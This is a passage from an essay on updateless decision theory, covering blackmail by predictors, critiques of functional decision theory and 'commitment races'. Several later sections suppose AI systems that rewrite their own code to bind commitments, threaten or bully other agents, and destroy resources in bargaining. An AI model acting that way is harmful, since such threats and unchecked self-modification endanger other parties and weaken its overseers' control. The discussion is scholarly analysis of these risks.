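This rule saves her from the endless payments, but her answer now depends on how she divides up her prior. The rule also fails if two hypotheses are exact opposites, so that any policy that gains on one loses on the other. The product then can't rise above zero, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer a policy that would help on all her other hypotheses. *Geometric UDT* acknowledges this and suggests that the rule can probably be improved. The wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, still describes the approach by its aim, which is to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence, and gives no general rule for which changes to allow.

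### Deferring to the last self who could have committed

In 2024, a researcher writing as Diffractor set out UDT1.01, which offers such a rule, although it chooses among the agent's past selves and does not change their priors. It starts from the ordinary reason for waiting. Suppose one of two acts is worth 10 and the other nothing, and an hour's thought would show which is better. Waiting the hour raises the average value of the choice from 5 to 10.

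Waiting can be a mistake for two reasons. An opponent may be able to see a commitment the agent makes now but be too weak to predict what she would decide later. The agent may also expect her later self to misjudge the consequences. If neither applies, she should decide later.

UDT1.01 separates the effects of an act according to where they fall, and evaluates each kind using the beliefs of a different self:

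- For effects on the future, the agent uses her present beliefs.
- For effects on the past, such as the driver's decision to stop for the hitchhiker, she uses the beliefs of the past self who stood to be affected.
- For effects on other branches, such as the other side of Omega's coin, she uses the beliefs of the latest self who didn't yet know which branch she was in.

A further term corrects for cases where an early self expected a later one to go wrong. In each case, the agent defers to the most recent self who could still have made the commitment and had a view about its results. Diffractor argues for this by ruling out the alternatives. A more recent self would already know the outcome and see no point in paying. An earlier self would prefer to wait and commit later, when better informed. The agent doesn't yet have her future self's beliefs. A self from another branch has no power to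 bind her, and when the coin is mathematical, there may be no fact about what she would have believed if pi had been different.

This rule gives a clear answer about the trillionth digit. The last self who didn't know the digit's parity thought it was as likely to be odd as even, so the agent pays. The trickster is a harder case because the last self who didn't know that powers of two are even may have been a small child, who could hardly have had a view about what paying the trickster would achieve. The requirement to have such a view probably excludes the child, but the rule doesn't specify how well informed the view has to be.

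The rule lets the agent break promises when the stakes change. If her earlier self would have committed to something to save one life, but she now finds that keeping the commitment would do far more harm than losing that life, she can act on her present beliefs.

It also reduces the number of beliefs she needs. With ten steps, and two acts and two possible observations at each step, she needs roughly two million numbers to track how her act in every situation affects every other situation, but only roughly two thousand to track how each future act affects her present expectations. She can then judge, for example, that keeping secrets generally serves her well, without working out where each benefit comes from. The number of beliefs still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Diffractor also admitted being somewhat confused about when to defer to past selves, and hadn't managed to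 combine the theory with a logical inductor.

### Supposing that the digit were different

All these proposals assume that when the digit is odd, Omega can tell what the agent would have done if it had been even. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's decision procedure with "heads" as its input. In a draft report from 2023, Soto explains why this doesn't work for a digit of pi. If Omega runs the procedure and tells it that an odd digit is even, the simulated agent may compute the digit, notice that the claim is false, and conclude that she is in a simulation. To prevent this, Omega would have to tamper with whatever part of her thinking computes the parity. There is no principled way to identify that part, since she might, for instance, check the result by a second method.

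In a later online discussion about the metaphysics of UDT, someone suggested treating the discovery of a mathematical fact as just another experience. The agent who seems to find that the digit is even might be a deluded copy inside Omega's forecast, while the real digit is odd. As with the coin, even a small chance of this makes paying worthwhile, and the argument doesn't require an impossible branch. The suggestion helps an agent who can't rule out a mistake in her reasoning, but its proposer conceded that it is much less useful to one who can hold the whole calculation in her mind at once. Dai remarked in the same discussion that updatelessness about coins fits well with the view that all possible worlds exist, but that it is unclear what view of reality would support updatelessness about mathematics.

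Dai had already written in September 2023, in a list of open problems titled *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that he no longer knew whether UDT was on the right track. Some of the problems directly concern logical updatelessness, including how to define what it means to suppose that a mathematical fact is different. He also asked how humans, who can't read their own source code, should reason about the links between their decisions and other people's.

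Indexical values, which depend on who or where the agent is, pose another problem. A woman about to be copied may want her copies to share her money, but afterwards each copy may want it all for herself. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming a utility function that doesn't change with the agent's position, though people seem to have values that do. UDT also turns questions about the probability of being a particular observer into questions about preference, and Dai wasn't sure where those preferences should come from.

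Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, was more optimistic. She thought that progress since Dai's early posts had supported UDT's recommendations in many specific cases, even if none of the old formalizations was right. She and Dai disagreed about the prior. Kosoy considers it subjective, because no prior does best in every universe and each suits agents in the universes it makes likely. She expected reasonable priors to lead to similar results. Dai said he would find a subjective or arbitrary prior unsatisfying. Kosoy's view is easier to accept when an agent has many chances to learn than when Omega asks it only once, about a single digit.

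## Blackmail by someone who predicts the victim's answer

In Alice's game of Chicken, some predictors might go straight whatever her policy was. A blackmail victim has a similar problem, since a policy of refusing to pay protects her only from people whose decision to blackmail her depends on that policy.

Suppose a man learns a secret that would cost a woman $1,000 if it became public, and he can demand $100 to keep quiet. Making the threat costs him $5 in time and risk, and once he has made it, he will publish unless she pays. They will never deal with each other again. Each cell of the table lists her result first.

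| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **He threatens her** | −$100, $95 | −$1,000, −$5 |
| **He leaves her alone** | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

If he can foresee her answer, he threatens her only if she would pay. She therefore loses nothing if her policy is to refuse, and $100 if it is to pay. But once a threat has arrived, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because losing $100 is better than losing $1,000, so a blackmailer who knows that she follows either theory can expect her to pay.

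Her refusal has to be very predictable to protect her. He spends $5 whether or not she pays and gets $100 if she does, so the threat is worth making whenever he thinks the chance of payment is above 5 per cent.

Threats are easier to deter when carrying them out also hurts the person who makes them. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, points out that this harm makes a threat hard to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a "mechanical blackmail" that removes the doubt. The blackmailer runs a program that will publish information, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each party, unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Nothing else can stop the program once it is running.

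The victim can't doubt this threat, but the blackmailer now has so much to lose that starting the program makes sense only if the chance of payment is above 99.9 per cent. The victim could deter the blackmailer by refusing to pay one time in a thousand, as long as the blackmailer could foresee those odds.

### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

Suppose a share u of blackmailers threaten everyone, because they can't predict their victims or don't care to, and the rest threaten only people who would pay. If the woman's policy is to pay, a blackmailer will always threaten her, and she loses $100. If her policy is to refuse, he will threaten her with probability u, and she loses 1,000u dollars on average.

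| Share who threaten everyone, u | Average loss if she refuses | Loss if she pays |
|---|---|---|
| **1 per cent** | $10 | $100 |
| **5 per cent** | $50 | $100 |
| **10 per cent** | $100 | $100 |
| **25 per cent** | $250 | $100 |

Refusing is better only when u is below one tenth, which is the demand divided by the damage. If the demand were $900, she should refuse unless more than nine in ten blackmailers threatened everyone. If it were $1, she should pay unless fewer than one in a thousand did.

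These figures are based on the assumption that everyone who learns her secret would threaten her if her policy were to pay. If only 30 per cent would, including 5 per cent who would threaten her whatever her policy, paying costs $30 on average and refusing costs $50. So she has to compare how many people she can deter with how many she can't, and refusing isn't justified just because few people are impossible to deter.

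Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar calculation for mechanical blackmail. They defend functional decision theory (FDT), which succeeded TDT and agrees with UDT about these cases. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. They say FDT recommends paying if the error rate is 0.011 per cent, but they probably meant 0.11 per cent, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011 per cent.

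When a woman whose policy is to refuse receives a threat, she is in the same position as the incumbent who meets the one entrant that couldn't foresee a price war. Refusing will cost her $900 more than paying, but under UDT she should still refuse if u was below one tenth in her prior.

### When the blackmailer ignores the victim's policy on purpose

So far, u has been a fact about the blackmailers that the victim can only estimate. But a blackmailer may decide to threaten everyone because he expects the threats to work.

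| Blackmailer's policy | She pays | She refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threaten only people who would pay** | −$100, $95 | $0, $0 |
| **Threaten everyone** | −$100, $95 | −$1,000, −$5 |

Suppose he fixes the second policy without regard to hers, and she takes it as given. Then u is 1 for her, and refusing would certainly cost her $1,000, so UDT recommends paying. He has moved logically first, as Row did in Chicken by going straight. If he instead takes her refusal as given, he leaves her alone. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

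A blackmailer can profit from ignoring the victim's policy even if few victims pay. Suppose a share g of victims would pay a blackmailer who threatens everyone but refuse one who responds to their policy, and the rest always refuse. Threatening everyone then earns him 100g − 5 dollars per victim, which is a profit if g is above 5 per cent. In mechanical blackmail, g would have to be above 99.9 per cent. Victims therefore have more to fear from blackmailers who can make threats at little cost to themselves.

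If a victim pays any blackmailer who has fixed his policy in advance, blackmailers have a reason to fix theirs. Suppose 5 per cent of blackmailers threaten everyone by temperament, and the other 95 per cent would do the same if it worked on her. If she pays blackmailers who threaten her regardless of her policy, they all do so, and she loses $100. If she refuses to pay even them, and the other 95 per cent foresee this before they choose a policy, only the 5 per cent threaten her, and she loses $50 on average. But if the other 95 per cent commit to threatening everyone without considering what she would do, refusing costs her $1,000.

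### Refusing threats while answering offers

In the 2009 discussion of Chicken, Yudkowsky suggested as a general rule that an agent shouldn't respond to most threats, because responding gives others a reason to make them. It should respond to offers that it wants others to have a reason to make. In his example, someone has resolved to destroy the universe, himself included, unless the agent pays a ransom. The agent resolves in advance to refuse and die with him, even if he has also resolved to ignore its decision. But if someone offers to trade silver for gold at a rate that benefits both, the agent resolves to accept. Yudkowsky counted this among the "scary issues" that his theory raised.

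To follow the rule, the agent has to tell a threat from an offer. "Pay me or I'll publish" and "pay me or I'll keep my silver" have the same form, since each speaker says what he will do if he is paid and if he isn't. The natural way to separate them is to compare both outcomes with a baseline. A threat leaves the victim worse off than the baseline whether she pays or not, while someone who declines an offer stays at the baseline.

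The baseline is hard to define, especially when each side wants to choose it. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a negotiator who says that his president is crazy and begs for some concession to take home. He claims he isn't threatening anyone and only wants help preventing what would otherwise happen.

In another example there, one person has water, another has food, and both will die if they don't trade. If the baseline is that both die, even a trade in which one side takes nearly everything counts as an offer. If the baseline is a trade that keeps both alive, holding out for more looks like a threat. Both dying is an odd default, since neither person would ever choose it.

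The same source calls a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he has taken of them the purest example of blackmail. But even here, whether he is making a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline. Suppose publication would cost the couple $1,000, he asks them for $100, and a newspaper would give him $60. Once he has the pictures, he is making an offer, because he will sell to the newspaper if they refuse, and both he and the couple would do better if they paid. But suppose it cost him $80 to follow them and take the pictures. He would lose $20 by selling to the newspaper, so he wouldn't have followed a couple he knew would refuse. Measured from the day before he took the pictures, he is therefore making a threat.

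Some commenters tried to define the default as what the other party would do if he didn't think a deal was possible. Another argued that the relevant comparison is with what people would do if they had different beliefs about one's own behaviour. This seems right, and UDT makes this comparison. The couple should refuse to pay if photographers foresee their answer before setting out, and should pay otherwise, whatever anyone calls the demand.

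Yudkowsky's rule is therefore a useful summary when most people who make threats, and most who make offers, respond to forecasts of the answer, but it can't replace the calculation. A victim who relies on the label "threat" or "offer" may pay a blackmailer who persuades her that his baseline is the natural one, or refuse someone her refusal could never have deterred.

A predictor can also extract money without threatening anything. Soares and Fallenstein describe an artificial agent that trades shares and sees a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She writes to ask the agent for $100 million only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

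An agent that follows EDT pays, because once it has the letter, paying is proof that there is no scandal, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. A policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, since the letter then arrives in the 99.6 per cent of cases without a scandal. A policy of refusing costs $0.6 million, the average loss from the scandal itself. CDT and UDT both recommend refusing. Comparing the two policies shows that refusing is better, even though a rule against giving in to threats wouldn't cover this letter.

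### Retro blackmail

An agent that follows CDT will often want to bind itself against blackmail. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, a researcher who can read the trading agent's code has built a virus that would cost her and the agent $150 million each. After its release, the agent can stop the virus only by sending her $100 million within a day. She releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. With these figures, refusing is the better policy unless more than two thirds of such researchers would release the virus regardless. A CDT agent pays once the virus is out, but if someone were about to steal its code, it would bind itself beforehand to refuse.

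In retro blackmail, the researcher has a copy of the agent's original code, from before it had any chance to change itself. The agent can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus, and she allows for this in her forecast. If the agent is the kind that would bind itself to refuse, she can work that out from the original code, and she leaves it alone. A free rewrite would therefore save $100 million, but a CDT agent turns it down:

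1. The researcher bases her forecast on what her copy of the code would do. The agent's own rewrite has no effect on that copy.
2. If the copy would bind itself, she won't release the virus, so the agent gains nothing by binding itself as well.
3. If the copy wouldn't bind itself, she will release the virus. The agent then loses $150 million if it has bound itself and $100 million if it hasn't.
4. Binding itself therefore never helps and may cost $50 million.

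The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher expects payment and gets it. An agent certain that its copy would decline would even pay $49 million to stop someone from making it refuse. If it thought there was a 20 per cent chance of this, it would pay up to $10 million.

The program that rewrote itself at seven o'clock made an exception for drivers who had read its earlier code. Here the same exception fully covers the researcher, because the original code predates any decision the agent makes, even one made on its first day, before anyone has stolen anything. A defender of CDT can't blame the loss on an inability to bind oneself, because the agent could have done so without giving anything up before the threat arrived.

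As with the hitchhiker, choosing a whole policy by the prior isn't enough. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that chose this way would refuse in the ordinary case but still pay in retro blackmail, because it would treat the copy's choice as independent. A UDT agent supposes that if it binds itself, the copy does too, so it expects to lose nothing by binding itself and $100 million by declining.

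One reader proposed a simpler remedy, acting as though one had committed before the universe began. One author replied that this works only when the link between two decisions goes back to a common cause. Two distant species might build agents that reason alike without any contact, and no earlier commitment would have affected both. That is a good reason not to define the theory by an imaginary date, but the problem of saying exactly which decisions are linked remains unsolved.

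### The criticism that a good policy doesn't justify the act

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) presents the objections he raised when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In his example, the victim has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it came out, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep it quiet. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and the victim is certain that she will never be in such a situation again.

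Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this doesn't help her now: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

If avoiding ruin is worth $1,000,000 to her, refusing is better by the prior only if fewer than one blackmailer in a million would threaten someone who refuses. A commenter pointed out in 2022 that FDT does recommend paying when the demand is small enough relative to the blackmailer's error rate. Schwarz agreed, but correctly answered that FDT still recommends refusing if the blackmailer is reliable enough. A real victim would have more reason to doubt the blackmailer's record than to believe that she was the one exception in a million, which may make the case seem stranger than it is. But doubting the record doesn't answer the objection, which applies equally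 to a demand for $100 when u is 5 per cent.

The two sides also measure success differently. Take 1,000 people who would pay $100 and 1,000 who would refuse, with u at 5 per cent. The payers lose $100,000 in total and the refusers lose $50,000. But the 50 refusers who receive threats lose $1,000 each, while no payer loses more than $100. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two groups as a whole. Schwarz prefers to ask which theory gives better results in a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and paying does better by that test. He admits that he can't prove his test is better, and that neither side can establish its verdict from neutral premises.

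Schwarz also thinks that people can deter blackmail without a new decision theory. A proud victim who would rather lose $1,000 than give in will refuse even if she follows CDT. In the example, her pride has to make paying feel at least $900 worse. Blackmailers who can see this will leave her alone. This may well be how people deter blackmail, and Schwarz notes that evolution could have favoured such feelings. But pride works by changing what the victim wants, so it doesn't help a victim without pride decide what to do. A proud victim also refuses even when half of all blackmailers threaten everyone and paying is the better policy.

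*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) offers a more extreme case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and she will burn to death if she takes that box. Taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The agent can see the bomb, and the predictor left a note saying that she had predicted the agent would take the right box. Nobody else is left in the universe, so the choice can't affect the agent's reputation or any future dealings.

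FDT recommends taking the left box. Judged by the prior, a policy of taking the right box costs $100, while a policy of taking the left box saves that money but carries a one-in-a-trillion-trillion risk of death. Taking the left box is the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. If she valued it at $10 million, she should take the right box only if the predictor erred more than once in 100,000 predictions.

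MacAskill thinks the recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. The woman in front of the bomb is certain of both, so she should not choose the option in which she burns to death.

MacAskill treats blackmail the way some causal theorists treat Newcomb's problem, where they would cultivate a disposition to take one box but still call taking one box irrational. He recommends assessing acts and dispositions separately, each by its own causal effects, and calls this view global CDT.

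He also objects that a predictor need not run the agent's algorithm or anything like it, which affects estimates of u. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. FDT would presumably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Similarly, a blackmailer who threatened Scots because most of them paid wouldn't be responding to any particular Scot's decision, and would count towards u.

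But MacAskill argues that no sharp line separates such rules of thumb from genuine predictions of the agent's reasoning. There may not even be a definite fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. Either it computes something different or its makers use the sign differently, and nothing about the machine determines which. This makes it hard for a victim to know which blackmailers her policy can influence, but it doesn't count against refusing those who clearly do respond to her policy.

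In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the son probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children. One commenter objected that the father's existence didn't depend on the father's own choice, so the two men can't have faced the same problem. Schwarz replied that the son needs only some reason to believe that they did. He thinks that here, as in the bomb case, FDT requires the agent to accept a loss for the sake of something that is no longer in doubt.

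### Replies, and theories of commitment

Demski answered in a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that UDT has a clear standard of success, expected utility according to the prior. The bomb case includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that the boxes could have been different. He proposed that every decision problem should include some way of putting agents into it, and that one should judge a theory by how its followers do under that whole arrangement. If a trillion trillion agents went through MacAskill's arrangement with a policy of taking the left box, about one would die and the rest would each save $100.

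MacAskill had objected to judging choices by the prior. He argued that someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has found that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski replied that UDT agrees, because the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever she turns out to like. This answers the sandwich example but not the bomb case. The woman facing the bomb can accept Demski's account of the whole arrangement and still ask why she should burn for the sake of agents who saved $100, when she may be the only one who ever faced this choice.

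Another reader noticed that the description doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, the forecast depended on her response to an empty box. Her response to seeing a bomb has no effect on that forecast, so UDT recommends taking the right box, which saves her life.

The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb. In that case the woman can't be sure that she isn't the simulation, whose choice of the left box would save the real agent $100. But she may care only about herself, not about another copy. UDT leaves out indexical values of this kind, so the reader thought that the bomb case counts against using the theory for human beings. He was less worried about AI systems, whose designers needn't give them such selfish values.

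The dispute continued in July 2026, when *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argued that decision theory becomes partly a matter of game theory whenever a predictor forecasts what an agent would do in situations that may not arise. This would explain why FDT and similar theories can look irrational in the unlikely case that the forecast is wrong. The comparison is helpful, but game theory doesn't necessarily support the victim's refusal. Subgame perfection would rule it out, just as it rules out the incumbent's price war.

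In another proposal from the same month, the writer tries to end the argument by reading FDT and UDT as theories of commitment, which say what an agent should bind herself to do, and leaving the question of which acts are rational to ordinary decision theory. Nearly everyone agrees that binding oneself against a blackmailer who can foresee the result would be good. An agent could therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She would then refuse blackmail, pay the driver in the hitchhiker case and take the box with the bomb, without claiming that she can change the past. In the bomb case, the writer imagines her weeping and cursing the predictor, but taking the left box out of loyalty to her past self.

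This makes the recommendations easier to understand and shows that critics and defenders agree more than they seem to. MacAskill's global CDT already allows someone to make the commitment if its effects are good enough. The two views differ over problems the agent never anticipated. The general commitment covers these too, but the writer doubts that global CDT would recommend paying in counterfactual mugging once the agent has seen the coin. The writer acknowledges that whether a human could keep such a commitment in front of a real bomb is a question for psychology.

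The writer also claims that making the commitment is good almost by definition. Retro blackmail is a counterexample if the agent starts out with CDT, because such an agent sees no benefit in committing after the researcher has copied its code. The writer replies that hardly anyone has modelled a human being closely enough for this to matter. That is plausible for people, but the researcher has the trading agent's original code.

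## Two agents that each commit before learning about the other

In blackmail, each side wants the other to respond to its commitment. If the blackmailer commits to threatening everyone and the victim commits to refusing, each before learning about the other, he makes the threat, she refuses to pay, and both lose. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this kind of contest a commitment race, and argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that it can push agents to commit long before they know enough to do it well.

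### Bullies and cowards

His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual. Such an agent considers only the expected consequences of each act and ignores how its options arose. If threatened, it doesn't hold the threat against whoever made it, and compares only the expected consequences of paying and refusing.

Kokotajlo says this makes the agent both a coward, because it adapts to whatever incentives others have created and gives in to threats it believes, and a bully, because it threatens anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. Concern for reputation usually restrains both tendencies. A child who cares only about consequences may still refuse to hand over his lunch money if he expects the bully to come back for more. But sometimes the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, to restrain the agent.

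If two agents each yield to any commitment they learn of, whichever commits first controls what the other does. So each wants to commit before learning of the other's commitment. But if both do this, neither is responding to the other, and their commitments may be incompatible. Kokotajlo worries that AI systems might rewrite themselves early on to punish bullying, and discover much later that they disagree about what bullying is.

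Parfit described part of this problem in 1984. In one example, a man with a bomb forces his companion on a desert island to work for him by threatening to blow it up. The companion frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, which leaves the man no reason to make any. Parfit remarks that this works only because the man foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore such a change. The companion's defence is a commitment too, so it also has to come first.

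### What it means to commit first

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn things, not clock time. Suppose Column commits on Monday to going straight and Row does the same on Tuesday, but neither hears about the other's commitment until Wednesday. Column gains nothing by committing earlier, and they crash. If Row hears of Column's commitment on Monday evening, Column is first and Row swerves. But if Column foresees on Monday that Row will commit on Tuesday, and swerves for that reason, Row is first although it acts a day later.

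In Kokotajlo's account, agents each learn and decide along their own timelines, and at every point their choices are "cravenly submissive to the commitments they've learned about". An agent can therefore avoid moving second by not learning about its opponent's commitments, but its opponent can do the same.

This can go wrong even if the agents can't predict each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in the demand during that time, their demands total 120 per cent of the resource.

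Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent that adopts UDT today uses its current probabilities to fix how it will treat every driver, blackmailer and trading partner it may meet. Its best policy is to make demands if it thinks many of them will foresee its policy and yield, but it may be best to give in to any it thinks have already committed to demands of their own. The agent can therefore still bully some and give in to others, based on what it believed when it fixed the policy.

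As with Demski's early stage, the agent has to decide how long to think before fixing its policy. More thought should produce a better policy, but it may also reveal what another agent has committed to. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

### Committing blind in Chicken

Suppose each driver in Chicken can either throw out the steering wheel at once, without looking, or wait to see what the other does. A driver who waits will swerve if the other has thrown out the wheel. If both wait, assume that they both swerve. Row's payoffs are then as follows:

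| | Column commits blind | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row commits blind** | 0 | 4 |
| **Row waits** | 1 | 3 |

Let q be the probability that Column commits blind. Row's expected payoff is 4(1 − q) if it commits and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q if it waits, so committing is better whenever q is below one half. If Row is sure that Column will wait, it gets 4 by committing and only 3 by waiting. Two drivers who each trust the other to wait therefore both have a reason to commit.

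In two equilibria, one driver commits and the other waits. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commits half the time. They crash one time in four and average 2 each, instead of the 3 they would get if both waited. The results are the same when the drivers toss coins in ordinary Chicken, because throwing out the wheel without looking amounts to going straight.

The result depends on what happens if both drivers wait. Suppose they then play ordinary Chicken, for an average of 2 each. Committing is now better as long as q, the probability that the other driver commits, is below two thirds. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits two thirds of the time and averages 1.33, and they crash about 47 per cent of the time. Agents therefore have more reason to race to commit when they expect little from waiting.

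A worse crash has the opposite effect. If crashing is worth −98 instead of 0, and drivers who both wait still get 3 each, committing is better only when q is below 1 per cent. In the symmetric equilibrium, the drivers crash once in 10,000 games and average 2.98 each. This is reassuring if each driver knows how likely the other is to commit.

But they may not know. In the original game, suppose each driver thinks the other has a 40 per cent chance of committing. Committing is then worth 2.4 and waiting 2.2, so both commit and crash every time. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) makes the general point that a conflict can look worth risking to each side beforehand, even though it can leave everyone worse off than some agreement would have.

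### Would capable agents foresee the trap?

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may not avoid the crash, because they have to choose their commitments before they are wise enough to foresee it and make better ones. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing. Both do better if they keep passing, but each would rather take the money one turn before the other does. Likewise, agents as a group would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

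Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, which people can't do, and that some systems might be harder to retaliate against. He adds that people do fight, especially where there is no government to stop them.

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. A sensible agent would refuse to yield often enough that the other agent gains nothing by committing. In Chicken, a driver can do this by going straight slightly more than one time in four against an opponent with no steering wheel. The opponent then averages less than the 3 he would get by waiting. The driver averages a little under 0.75 against a committed opponent, instead of the 1 he would get by always swerving, but he should meet few such opponents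 if they can foresee his policy.

Kokotajlo agreed that agents worth calling rational would probably handle the problem well, though he wouldn't call such agents consequentialists. He was less confident about the AI systems people will build. An expert asked for a theory of rational choice today will probably offer CDT, EDT or the best responses of game theory, all of which are consequentialist in his sense. Dai was even more doubtful. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

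DiGiovanni identifies a deeper weakness in Yudkowsky's answer. Refusing deters only an opponent who takes the refusal as given. An opponent might instead reason that it will lose bargaining power if it softens its demands whenever someone refuses them. It then commits to its demand regardless, for the same reason that the refuser commits to refusing. DiGiovanni is right that neither policy has a better claim to be the one the other responds to.

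How much this matters in practice depends on how common such opponents are. Kokotajlo expects evolution, culture and experience to have given many agents some defence against exploitation. If all the other drivers would wait, but more than a quarter would never give way to someone who had committed, committing would be worth less than 3. He doesn't claim this solves the problem, and an agent that can't be exploited may still suffer if others carry out their threats.

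Similarity between the agents could also prevent a race to commit. Two exact copies that know they will make the same choice each get 0 if they commit and 3 if they wait, so they wait. If Row's decision theory takes the link between similar agents' choices into account, waiting is still better for Row when more than one opponent in four is certain to choose as Row does, whatever the other opponents do.

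DiGiovanni doubts that many bargainers will be linked in this way. Two agents who accept the same decision theory may still model the situation differently or notice different evidence. An agent that expects its opponent to yield also has a reason to make its decision independent of the opponent's, if it can.

Researchers have begun to examine such questions in language models. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan 2025) considers agents that influence each other without communication or any other causal contact. According to a comment on related experiments, some recent models tend to bring up this kind of reasoning in games, which seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies. The commenter also warns that other models may exploit a model that simply expects them to reason as it does. In Chicken, such a model would wait, and would get a payoff of 1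 against any opponent that had committed.

### Can an agent choose what to learn?

Kokotajlo later suggested that an agent could keep improving its general reasoning but put off thinking in detail about what potential opponents might do until it had found bargaining strategies with good properties. This would remove much of the pressure to commit early, since an agent can't yield to threats it hasn't learned of yet.

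It is hard for an agent to reason about bargaining in general without learning about its opponent. If it works out how most agents behave in Chicken, it has learned something about the one it will meet. Even if it can avoid this, not knowing about its opponent only keeps it from being the one who yields. It still has to choose a strategy compatible with its opponent's, and the opponent may be choosing with just as little knowledge.

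One reader proposed a more literal way to avoid learning: driving blindfolded. The other driver then gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to do so. Kokotajlo replied that the drivers could still crash if each expected the other to be watching. The blindfolds end the race to discard steering wheels but leave the drivers in ordinary simultaneous Chicken, where the symmetric equilibrium again gives them 2 each.

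Others object that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid learning about its opponent's commitment, since it can learn of it and still not swerve. If opponents know that it will crash rather than give in to bullying, they may not try to bully it.

DiGiovanni accepts that open-minded updatelessness can prevent some foolish commitments. But an open-minded updateless agent still has a reason not to let its demand depend on its opponent's, and so does an updateless opponent. Suppose two such agents are driving toward each other, and each starts with a 40 per cent estimate that the other will go straight regardless. Both adopt a policy of going straight regardless. Even if each later learns exactly what the other has decided, neither uses this knowledge, and they crash. Both therefore face Soto's trade-off between using information and keeping the benefits of ignoring it.

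### Is the problem merely technical?

A post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that agents don't need to rush to commit. An agent has to commit before it simulates its opponent and reads the opponent's commitment, but it can put off the simulation for as long as it likes. The only other limit is that it must commit before it has thought for so long that simulating it would take too much computation for anyone. It can therefore take its time working out a moderate commitment, adopt it, and only then look at what the other agent has done.

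Agents dividing something can moderate their demands, whereas a driver in Chicken can only swerve or go straight. In the post's example, two agents each commit to demanding a share of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the whole pie, each agent destroys any part of the other's share that exceeds what its own demand left over. It also destroys a further half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51 per cent, each ends up with 47 per cent.

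The extra half point is meant to deter agents from gambling on a high demand. Without it, an agent facing someone who demands 51 per cent would end up with 49 per cent whether it had demanded 50 or 70, so it might as well demand 70 in case it meets someone who asks for only 30.

The same rule gives much worse results when the demands overlap by more:

| Each agent demands | Each ends up with | Share of the pie destroyed |
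|---|---|---|
| **51 per cent** | 47 per cent | 6 per cent |
| **55 per cent** | 35 per cent | 30 per cent |
| **60 per cent** | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |

The post assumes that superintelligent agents can guess each other's demands well enough to keep the overlap small. That is plausible if they know a lot about each other's origins, but two demands of 60 per cent, as in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, would destroy most of the pie.

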